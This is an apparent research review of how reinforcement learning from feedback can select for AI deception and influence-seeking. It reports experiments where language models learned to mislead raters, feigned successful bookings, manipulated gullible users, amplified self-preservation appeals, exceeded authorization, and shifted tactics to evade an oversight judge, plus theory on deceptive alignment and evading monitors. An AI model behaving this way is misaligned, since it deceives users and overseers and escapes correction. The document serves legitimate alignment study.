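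Others expect Alex to learn honesty early and keep it. Children learn not to steal while they are easy to catch, and most still don't steal as adults, even when they could get away with it. Similarly, Alex might get caught trying clever tricks early in training and develop a lasting aversion to them.

Cotra doubts that such an aversion would survive consistent rewards for deception. She also thinks Alex would never resemble an innocent child, because it would have read many papers about reinforcement learning before its first reward. Her first reply assumes that Alex keeps trying new tricks after early penalties. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives reason to doubt that assumption.

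Cotra would be more confident that researchers can foresee when training will miss the highest-scoring strategy if they had made many such predictions successfully. For example, they might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. She sees the expectation that Alex will stay honest as a prediction of the same type. That is a fair challenge to optimists, although her own expectation that Alex will learn to play the training game is also a prediction about a process that nobody understands well.

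A machine learning researcher objected on different grounds, estimating the chance that this method could automate all of scientific research at approximately zero. Research projects take a long time and are hard for people to judge, and reinforcement learning from human feedback had worked best on short tasks with frequent rewards. Developers have since trained agents on long tasks with a single reward at the end, so this obstacle looks smaller than it did in 2022. The objection concerns one of Cotra's assumptions and doesn't address what would follow if the method worked.

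In March 2023, Cotra told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that her estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI had fallen from its peak. Her reasons were that the public and academic researchers had reacted more cautiously to new models than she expected, and that she now saw more promising options for alignment research. These reasons make companies less likely to race forward with a naive safety effort, but they do not change her argument about what would happen if companies did so.

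### Reward hacking that depends on not getting caught

Ngo and colleagues restate the part of the argument that concerns training, summing up the effect of punishment as "Penalizing misbehavior rewards subtle misbehavior". They call it *situationally-aware reward hacking* when a policy behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in its scoring only when it predicts that supervisors won't notice. For instance, the policy might work out which lies researchers could expose with tools for inspecting a model's internals, and tell only lies that those tools would miss.

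An earlier version by Ngo and colleagues adds that a policy might offer favourable reasons for bad actions. It cites an experiment in which the correct answer to every earlier question had been "A". Language models followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, then gave plausible explanations that didn't mention it. This shows that a model's explanation can conceal what influenced its answer, but not that the models had predicted what a rater would notice.

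The definition of situationally-aware reward hacking covers only behaviour during training, so a policy can meet it without having aims that outlast the task. Ngo and colleagues treat longer-term aims separately, under the name *deceptive alignment*. Like Christiano's influence-seeker, a deceptively aligned policy earns high reward in order to be deployed, but it also does so to keep training from changing its goals.

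They illustrate this with two policies that both want something the developers penalise. The short-sighted policy takes it immediately, and training modifies that policy until it no longer does so. The far-sighted policy behaves well throughout training, so training does not change its goal, and it takes what it wants afterwards. As in the worked example with three dispositions, punishment favours the far-sighted policy over the short-sighted one but not over an honest one.

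Ngo and colleagues also suggest how small deceptions could lead to larger ones. Each time a policy exploits its scoring, training may reinforce a tendency to reason about how to affect the feedback. If so, a policy that began with separate tricks could end up pursuing reward more generally, as Cotra expects. They present this as one possible pathway and do not test it.

### Models that guess the grading rubric

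The 2026 post *Demand characteristics* proposes an explanation for how models come to reason about reward. Psychologists use this term for cues that let people guess the purpose of an experiment and change their behaviour to suit it. Before a language model is trained with rewards, it is trained on text about RLHF, reward models and safety tests, so it may try to guess what the grader is looking for when it gets a task. If the rubric is imperfect, a good guess can score better than doing the task, and training then reinforces the guessing.

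This doesn't require the model to want reward or to be protecting a goal. The advantage disappears if the rubric captures exactly what the developers want, and in that case honesty also scores as well as playing Cotra's training game.

The post's main evidence comes from an experimental model studied by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. During reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, the share of runs in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. It speculated about what the scoring might reward and searched for files named "grader". This is a significant change from 2022, when Cotra wrote that the models of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game.

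The figures compare two stages in the training of a single model. They show that it reasoned about evaluation more often, but not that this reasoning raised its scores. *Demand characteristics* acknowledges that a model with a hidden goal might search for the grading script too. The researchers only observed the model in settings that resembled tests, so nobody knows whether it would reason the same way in ordinary use.

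One proposed experiment is to convince a model that nobody is evaluating it. If it was only guessing at the rubric, it should guess less, whereas a schemer might continue to pursue its goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) similarly measure reward-seeking by giving a model contrasting beliefs.

Guessing a rubric correctly helps a model predict what graders will notice, though it doesn't give the model any influence. Selection for patience depends on this ability to predict. Developers could penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions the evaluation, but the model might then learn to keep guessing without writing its guesses down.

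## Experiments in which language models learned to mislead raters and target vulnerable users

Cotra's Alex misleads the people who rate it because a convincing answer sometimes scores higher than an honest one. In experiments from 2025, two teams looked for similar behaviour in much weaker language models, without instructing them to deceive anyone. In the first experiment, training made wrong answers more convincing to human raters. In the second, a chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the few users who rewarded it while treating everyone else well.

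### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Problems had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

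No person scored the models during training. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for the programming task, so they watched how people check programs. Because people mostly wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). The correlation for the full set of tests was only 0.49.

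People then judged the models' work from before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, 35 freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

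| Measure | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real accuracy hardly improved in any of the three setups, and Wen and colleagues measured a fall of 1.8 points in the first. In the second, raters did worse than chance at judging the trained model's answers. The last row of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the model failing on different problems. Between 71% and 90% of individual raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters don't explain the increase either.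 The programming raters even spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

Wen and colleagues read the raters' explanations to find out what had changed. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained version sometimes invented evidence that was irrelevant or nonsensical, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version argued consistently and invented better evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with a fabricated quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

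The trained programming model's faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, though the model had never seen them. The untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first test. In one pair, the rater judged the trained model's program correct although it passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% and was recognized as faulty. The trained model's code was also harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their own simple tests, the kind of check the model had learned to pass.

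As a control, the researchers rewarded models for actual correctness instead. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A reading test without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the experiment's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found a serious flaw in the reading half. During training, the model received only about the first tenth of each passage. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could score an argument on how good it sounded but not on whether it was true.

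The critics reran the setup that used the Chatbot Arena reward, without the human raters. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and changed the prompts, partly so that the model would reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

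They also kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the failure to learn, while the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

Chandna and colleagues report that the original team defended the missing information as part of the design, because real evaluators don't have time to check everything either. This defence has some merit, but the human raters in the study at least had the passage, and a grader that never sees it can check far less than a hurried person can. Accuracy had almost no connection with reward in this setup, so by the covariance rule, training could only favour whatever else made an argument score well.

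The critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers, but it weakens the inference that ordinary RLHF would have produced those answers. The corrected run suggests that a model can earn reward more easily by being accurate when it can find the answer and the grader can check it. But the critics corrected only one of the three setups, and nobody has tested whether the remaining errors would fool people more easily.

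The programming result is more credible. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, and its reward resembled how people check a program.

### A chatbot trained on its users' approval

The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had co-led the second experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot is trained on feedback from its users instead of paid raters. Companies have reasons to want this, since user ratings are free and satisfied users come back.

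The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already undergone safety training. A language model played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers took the best- and worst-rated conversations and used them as good and bad examples to update the chatbot. They then collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The training covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different starting points in all:

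| Conversation | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and then decides | Leave out the dangers, so that more users go ahead |
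| Politics | The user's question gives away an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the chatbot behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the algorithm had no special way of searching for new strategies and could only reinforce variations that the chatbot happened to produce. Small differences between mostly harmless replies were apparently enough for training to produce the harmful behaviour.

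At first, every simulated user was what the researchers call *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. This is realistic for the bookings, where no user can see the hidden error, but less so for the therapy conversations, where many real people would prefer a difficult truth. The advice conversations are artificial too, because users who did the harmful thing then had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly.

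### Finding the two users in a hundred

The researchers therefore repeated the therapy training with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. Before each conversation, the chatbot received a note about the user's history. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to act normally with the rest.

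The chatbot's reply to the same message could change completely depending on how a note described the user. In one comparison, a chef named Mateo says that he has been shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. When the note describes him as independent, the chatbot praises his honesty and offers to help him understand his anger. When the note describes him as gullible, the chatbot tells him that his staff and family are weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

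Training can reward a chatbot for targeting gameable users even if they make up only 2% of the population. Suppose that encouraging harm gains one point from a gameable user and loses one from anybody else. A chatbot that encouraged harm to everyone would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per conversation, while one that did so only to gameable users would average 0.02. The exact solution to the RLHF objective also sets the odds between replies separately for each prompt, so the best-scoring reply to a gameable user is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or half of it.

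The chatbot does have to recognise gameable users, though. Suppose a phrase appears in the messages of 90% of gameable users and 10% of other users. If half of all users are gameable, 90% of the people who use the phrase are gameable, and targeting them gains points. If only 2% of all users are gameable, about 16% of the people who use the phrase are, and targeting them would lose points.

Williams and colleagues also found targeting when the cues were arbitrary traits or subtle differences in the first message, and even when the chatbot could learn about the user only from a second exchange. But half the users in those tests were gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the result relied on notes that came close to stating who was gullible. The experiments therefore showed that rarity alone doesn't protect vulnerable users, but not that a model can pick out a rare group from faint signals.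 A commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations might have many strong signals.

### Tests that missed the change and repairs that moved it

The researchers gave the trained chatbots public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. Its harmful behaviour depended on notes that the tests didn't include. When another language model read conversations like those from training, it could recognise the blatant cases in therapy and politics but often missed the subtler ones in booking and advice. Outsiders who test a finished model usually don't have such conversations.

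Adding safety examples to the training data did little to improve the chatbot's behavior in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

The researchers also tried having GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto the harmful ones, so that training would not reward them. They gave it several kinds of instructions, and in one version they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked consistently. In the therapy and politics settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones it missed.

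In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking. One simulated user wanted a pass for an international film festival but was worried about reading so many subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. A user would eventually have discovered a false booking but might never suspect this steering.

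This closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy that Arbital describes, and it's the clearest example so far of oversight removing a visible tactic and leaving a less visible one in its place. It doesn't seem to require much planning. Williams and colleagues gave trained chatbots a private space to reason in and found some reasoning that looked like deliberate manipulation. Reasoning that justified the harmful advice was much more noticeable, as if the chatbot had persuaded itself.

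### How close this comes to hidden influence

Both experiments fit the pattern of direct selection better than the robot hand does, because they compare behaviour before and after training. Misleading behaviour occurred during training, earned reward that better-informed graders would not have given, and became more common. In Lang and colleagues' terms, observed return rose without a matching rise in true return.

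The second experiment also bears on the seventh condition, that the policy acts differently depending on whether evaluators would notice. The therapy chatbot treated some users differently from others, and those users were its evaluators. But it had learned to distinguish them by whether they would approve, which is a weaker ability than predicting what an overseer would discover. It could learn this without detecting that it was in training and without having aims beyond the conversation.

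The first condition is still mostly unmet. The models in the first experiment gained only approval. In the advice conversations, the chatbot did affect what users chose to do, and this raised its later ratings, so it used something like influence to earn reward. But the conversations lasted only two turns, and the chatbot gained no new access, lasting trust or control over its future training. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, though they attributed this to unstable training.

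Another weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues point out that trying this on real people would be expensive and might be unethical. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward such behaviour. That seems plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how large that fraction is or how easily a model could recognise its members. GPT-4o is a better test because OpenAI trained it partly on real users' ratings. The danger is different with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it and can only learn tricks that work on most people.

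All the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and are now old. It's hard to say whether more capable models would mislead people more or less. They can mislead more skilfully, but they can also do more of the work properly, as the jump to 72% accuracy on the reading task suggests.

### Using a lie detector to decide who checks an answer

One response to these results is to give evaluators information that they can't get from reading the answer. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested one such method at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They trained their lie detector, a simple statistical classifier, on a model's internal activity as it finished honest and deceptive replies.

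The detector then helps to label the comparisons from which a reward model learns. Replies that look honest go to a cheap evaluator, who is easily fooled. Suspicious ones go to an expensive evaluator, who recognises lies. The researchers simulated both by giving the truth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truth in about 73% of comparisons and a detected lie in only about 12%. If the detector catches a fraction t of all lies, the share of comparisons that a lie wins is

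$$0.73\,(1-t) + 0.12\,t$$

At t = 0.6 this is about 36%, so the labels already favour honesty on average. But a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of lie may still learn to score the undetected ones above the truth. At t = 0.99, it has few undetected lies to learn from.

The results fit this account, as higher detection rates led to more honest models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the labelling data, the share of replies that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in a 405-billion-parameter one. Larger models were already more honest before reinforcement learning began, and the method kept them close to that starting point, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from reward models scoring lies lower.

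Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version that marks down every suspicious reply instead of sending it to an expensive evaluator. It worked about as well at high detection rates, with an undetected deception rate of roughly 10–20%.

False alarms are the main practical problem. They were rare when the detector was trained on the same kind of replies it later checked. When the replies came from a different source, a detector for an eight-billion-parameter model could flag more than half of the truthful ones. False alarms waste the expensive evaluator's time in the full method and penalise truthful replies in the cheaper version.

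The researchers used their detector only to label data, because models can learn to evade a detector if training directly penalises them for triggering it. They also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. Every comparison paired a lie with the truth, the conversation contained the evidence of the lie, and simulated evaluators did the labelling. They didn't test models that reason at length before answering.

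A lie detector might not have helped Wen and colleagues. They tried a similar classifier on their own models, and it did little better than chance. The same approach had scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, using a standard measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 50%. The classifier may have done poorly on the programming model because that model often didn't represent internally that its program was wrong. If so, there was no lie to detect, and raters would have needed help checking the program itself.

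### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

A second response is to leave the evaluator's mistakes in place and tell the model about them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, they tell the model that a much better evaluator will judge its work, and hope that it behaves accordingly.

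Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, then asked it for new articles under the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Randomly shuffled labels gave 49.4%, so the extra text alone didn't help. But the original model, before any of this training, scored 82.0% when asked to be unbiased, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness. Another caveat is that the grading model came from the same family as the model that wrote the training examples.

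The second test dealt with sycophancy. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, rejecting it earned 1 point and accepting it earned s points, where s measured how easily flattery swayed the evaluator. If the answer was right, accepting it earned at least 1 point and rejecting it earned nothing.

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If it is spread evenly over that range, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. Checking the sums therefore earns a model more on average than agreeing with everyone only if it knows s and can reject wrong answers when s is below 1.

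The researchers then told the model that s was zero. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for the model without labels, and its overall accuracy was 73.8% rather than 51.5%. These figures are averages over nine training runs, of which six learned to use the labels and three stayed sycophantic. The model had also seen many examples in which a strict evaluator made honesty more rewarding, so an even stricter evaluator was a fairly small change.

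Harris and colleagues present both tests as a proof of concept on short, simple tasks. Labels are harder to write for hidden influence. Developers can describe a political slant or a weakness for flattery once they know about it, but they often haven't noticed a blind spot, and would have to hope that the model's idea of an ideal evaluator covers it. The method also teaches a model to adjust its honesty to the evaluator it expects. In the arithmetic test, the model accepted more wrong answers when the label described an evaluator who was easier to flatter.

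## An experiment in which human preferences amplified a trait nobody was rating

The raters Wen and colleagues recruited accepted wrong answers because the answers misled them. Hahm and colleagues studied a case in which raters make the right choice. They built a model whose better answers also carried an unrelated trait, frequent use of the word "AI", and put it through ordinary preference training. The raters chose the better answers, and the trained model used the word every time.

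### From a fair comparison to a biased model

Comparisons don't record why an answer won, so if a model tends to use the word "AI" in its good answers and not in its bad ones, people who choose the better answer also reward the word. To create such a model, Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to imitate answers written by GPT-4.1-mini. The answers that contained "AI" were accurate and safe, while the others told the user to do harmful things and gave no warning. The trained model used the word in 42.4% of its answers to requests that contained the phrase "can you", and in 11.8% of its other answers. The phrase works like a hidden trigger, but a later version of the experiment without any trigger gave similar results.

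Preference training then followed the usual stages. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. To check whether people would judge the same way, the researchers had 20 volunteers from a crowdworking site pick the best and worst answers to 1,000 prompts.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
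|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 | Only the better answer has the keyword | 41.21% |
| | Only the worse answer has it | 0.12% |
| Pairs chosen by people | Only the better answer has the keyword | 36.05% |
| | Only the worse answer has it | 1.31% |
| Reward model | Scores the keyword version higher in matched pairs | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | Share of answers with the keyword, before and after | 0.194 → 1.00 |
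| Best-of-16 sampling | Same share, for one answer and for the best of 16 | 0.20 → 0.60 |

Each matched pair consisted of two answers with nearly the same content, one with the keyword and one without. When GPT-4.1 judged pairs like these, it preferred the answer without the keyword in 79.4% of cases. The labelling model therefore had a mild preference against the keyword, yet its labels produced a reward model that favoured it.

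The answers also got better as the keyword spread. A developer who tracked only answer quality would have thought the training was going well.

### What the covariance rule explains

The covariance rule predicts how fast the keyword should spread. The reward model gave answers with the keyword an average of 6.57 points and answers without it −1.91, so at the start of training

$$\mathrm{Cov}(t,r) = 0.194 \times 0.806 \times \big(6.57 - (-1.91)\big) \approx 1.33$$

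The share therefore rises at first by about 1.3 percentage points for every 0.01 increase in η, the strength of optimisation. If every answer scored exactly its group's average, the share would reach 36% at η = 0.1 and 94% at η = 0.5. The reinforcement learning run used a drift penalty β of 0.001, which corresponds to an η of 1,000. Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, but a rise to 100% is unsurprising with such a weak penalty. Best-of-16 sampling can pick an answer with the keyword only if at least one of the 16 contains it, which may be why the share stopped at 60%.

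Only a little of the 8.48-point gap comes from the keyword itself. In the matched pairs, adding it raised the average score by 0.61 points, from 5.23 to 5.84. Most of the gap must exist because this model's other answers were bad. If so, training with a reward model that doesn't score the keyword itself any higher should also make it more common.

Hahm and colleagues found this with four public reward models that had not been trained on their data. In matched pairs, all four usually scored the answer without the keyword higher. One of them, Skywork-Reward, scored the keyword versions about 4.5 points lower on average. But among the answers the language model wrote itself, Skywork-Reward scored those with the keyword about 31 points higher, and the keyword became more common in training with each of the four. The same arithmetic applies to the grabs in the worked example. A rater who dislikes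 an assistant's requests for access could still promote them if the answers that contain them are much better than the rest.

The reward model's learned bias matters more when developers use it to train another model. The researchers used reward models built from the biased comparisons to train two models whose good answers were no more likely than their bad ones to mention AI. The keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a separate test, they mixed biased comparisons into an ordinary dataset, and amplification appeared once these made up 5% of it.

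A control suggests that the keyword became more common because it was linked to answer quality. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, best-of-16 sampling raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise. In the equal-quality version, the keyword appeared only in the worse answer in 9.21% of pairs and only in the better one in 5.74%.

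### Brand promotion, self-preservation and requests for resources

Using a particular word is very different from having influence. Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other traits, using only best-of-N sampling, and all nine became more common. Three were kinds of propaganda, three promoted a brand (Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike), and three were *instrumental goals*, meaning aims that help with many other aims.

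| Trait | Only the better answer has it | Only the worse answer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Brand promotion | 37–39% | 0.02–0.16% |
| Self-preservation | 31.76% | 0.06% |
| Requests for resources | 43.36% | 1.46% |
| Improving its own reasoning | 42.32% | 0.23% |

The names of these traits are more alarming than the behavior they describe. An answer showed "resource acquisition" if it "collaboratively requests additional information, data, or resources" to make the conversation more useful. A good assistant often does this when a question is unclear. The self-preservation answers were more worrying because they stressed how useful the AI was and what people would lose by turning it off.

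None of these answers gained the model anything, since nobody gave it resources or decided whether to keep it running, so the case fails the first of the eight conditions. The traits were also visible to any rater who read the answers. The experiment does show that a trait can spread because the comparisons have no place to record it, even if raters see it. But nobody was punishing an open version of the trait, so the experiment doesn't test whether punishment pushes a trait into places where raters don't look.

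### Repairs that cost quality

Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models that other researchers had designed to resist misleading correlations. InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict which answer the rater chose. RRM adds comparisons between answers to different prompts, so that the reward model learns to ignore features unrelated to the prompt. WARM averages the weights of several reward models.

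| Reward model | Highest keyword share in reinforcement learning | Score against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 0.59 | up to 0.64 |
| RRM | 0.67 | up to 0.70 |
| WARM | 1.00 | above 0.90 |

The last column counts a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The two methods that limited the keyword also limited the improvement in quality. In best-of-N sampling, none of the three methods made much difference.

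Collecting fresh comparisons worked somewhat better, though slowly. After the first round, the trained model used the keyword in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had it in both answers and no longer favoured it. Over five rounds, the share of pairs in which only the better answer had the keyword fell from 41% to 17%. In the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly.

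This trade-off follows from how the researchers built the model. It had few good answers without the keyword, so anything that suppressed the keyword also suppressed the good answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would keep a trait at its starting rate, which is to subtract λ points from every answer that has it:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

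Here m₁ is the average of exp(ηr) over answers with the trait, and m₀ is the same average over answers without it. If every answer scored its group's average, λ would be 8.48, the whole gap. That would cancel both the reward for the keyword and the reward for the quality that came with it. The correction also requires a detector for the trait. A keyword is easy to detect, but developers wouldn't know to look for a trait they are unaware of, such as an assistant's habit of collecting spare permissions.

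Another approach adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the ties that most reduce a reward model's reliance on such features. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, this could remove the 0.61 points that the keyword earned alone, but not the much larger gap in quality. Hahm and colleagues likewise conclude that changing the reward model is not enough, and that developers need to separate quality from the trait somewhere in the process.

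The researchers also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. It flags prompts on which the model's answers fall into two distinct groups, with one scoring higher. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and two for an ordinary one. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, but only 44% of those prompts contained the trigger.

### Where the correlation could come from

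The study's main limitation is that the researchers introduced the correlation themselves. They also made it extremely strong. By the figures above, the keyword's presence accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the reward model's scores. The study shows that selection would amplify such a trait, but Hahm and colleagues leave open whether one would arise in ordinary training.

Training can amplify a trait nobody is rating, at least one as trivial as a keyword. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI described how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward scored answers with creature words above other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to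 answers without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because later training reused model-written answers. OpenAI began to investigate because users complained about the model's tone. Goblins are easy to spot, but users would have much less to complain about if a model had learned to seek permissions it didn't need.

Ordinary preference data contain other correlations of this kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models give higher scores for length, flattery and expressed confidence, and argues that correcting one bias shifts the pressure onto the others. When *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated such features, reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. But the correlations in ordinary data are usually much weaker than the one Hahm and colleagues built. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026)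 examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

A reward model's bias need not come from the human raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". Such differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models under identical conditions. This shows that identical human judgments can produce different rewards, although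 favouring words about freedom and success is not the same as favouring AI systems that gain power.

None of this involves influence, but there is a theoretical reason to expect people's choices to favour influence in particular: people value useful means as well as ends. A rater may prefer a clip in which an assistant has just obtained access, expecting the access to help later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that standard reward learning can then treat the access as valuable in itself.

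Invented numbers can illustrate their example. An agent waits 50 steps for a key, loses 1 point for the step in which it holds the key, and then opens a door worth 100 points. Repeating this cycle earns about 1.9 points per step. Suppose the learned reward mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent holding the key. The cycle then appears to earn about 2 points per step, and holding the key forever appears to earn 5. The agent therefore keeps the key, never opens the door, and loses 1 point per step under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues chose an environment that is especially sensitive to this error, and they concede that their definition of it is probably too strict to fit real cases.

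Influence can also improve the work, so the correlation could arise even if raters made no mistakes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how much an agent's actions could affect its later surroundings. On a simulated shop's administration pages, entering a valid login scored 0.268 bits and entering an invalid one scored −0.094. (The negative value comes from the approximation.) The valid login let the agent do its task and also gave it control over much more of the site.

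But that agent needed the login. Training would favour excess access only if the excess also helped, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of tasks. One model, GLM 5.3, completed almost every task and had the highest rates of completing a task while exceeding its authorisation, up to 24.8%. There may be a link between success and overreach, but a model that finishes more tasks also has more chances to count towards that rate. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many leading models chose more powerful tools even when weaker ones were enough. Selection could act on that habit, but if the weaker tool does the job equally well, a score for the finished task gives the stronger one no advantage, and the habit would persist through neutral survival.

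Behaviour that looks like a deliberate attempt to gain power is rarer. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave leading models access to a computer system and flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of runs. Human checkers reviewed 51 of the flags and rejected 11. Such rates don't show whether runs with the behaviour would have earned more reward than runs without it.

Developers can sometimes keep a model from learning an unwanted trait along with good solutions. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) specified how much authority each task required and trained a small model against using more. Excess-authority events fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Unlike Hahm and colleagues' model, this one could evidently learn good solutions without the unwanted trait. The method requires someone to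 work out in advance how much access is enough.

A trait might even grow without appearing in the scored behaviour. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated game against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to exploit the opponent and then made more selfish choices in unrelated tests.

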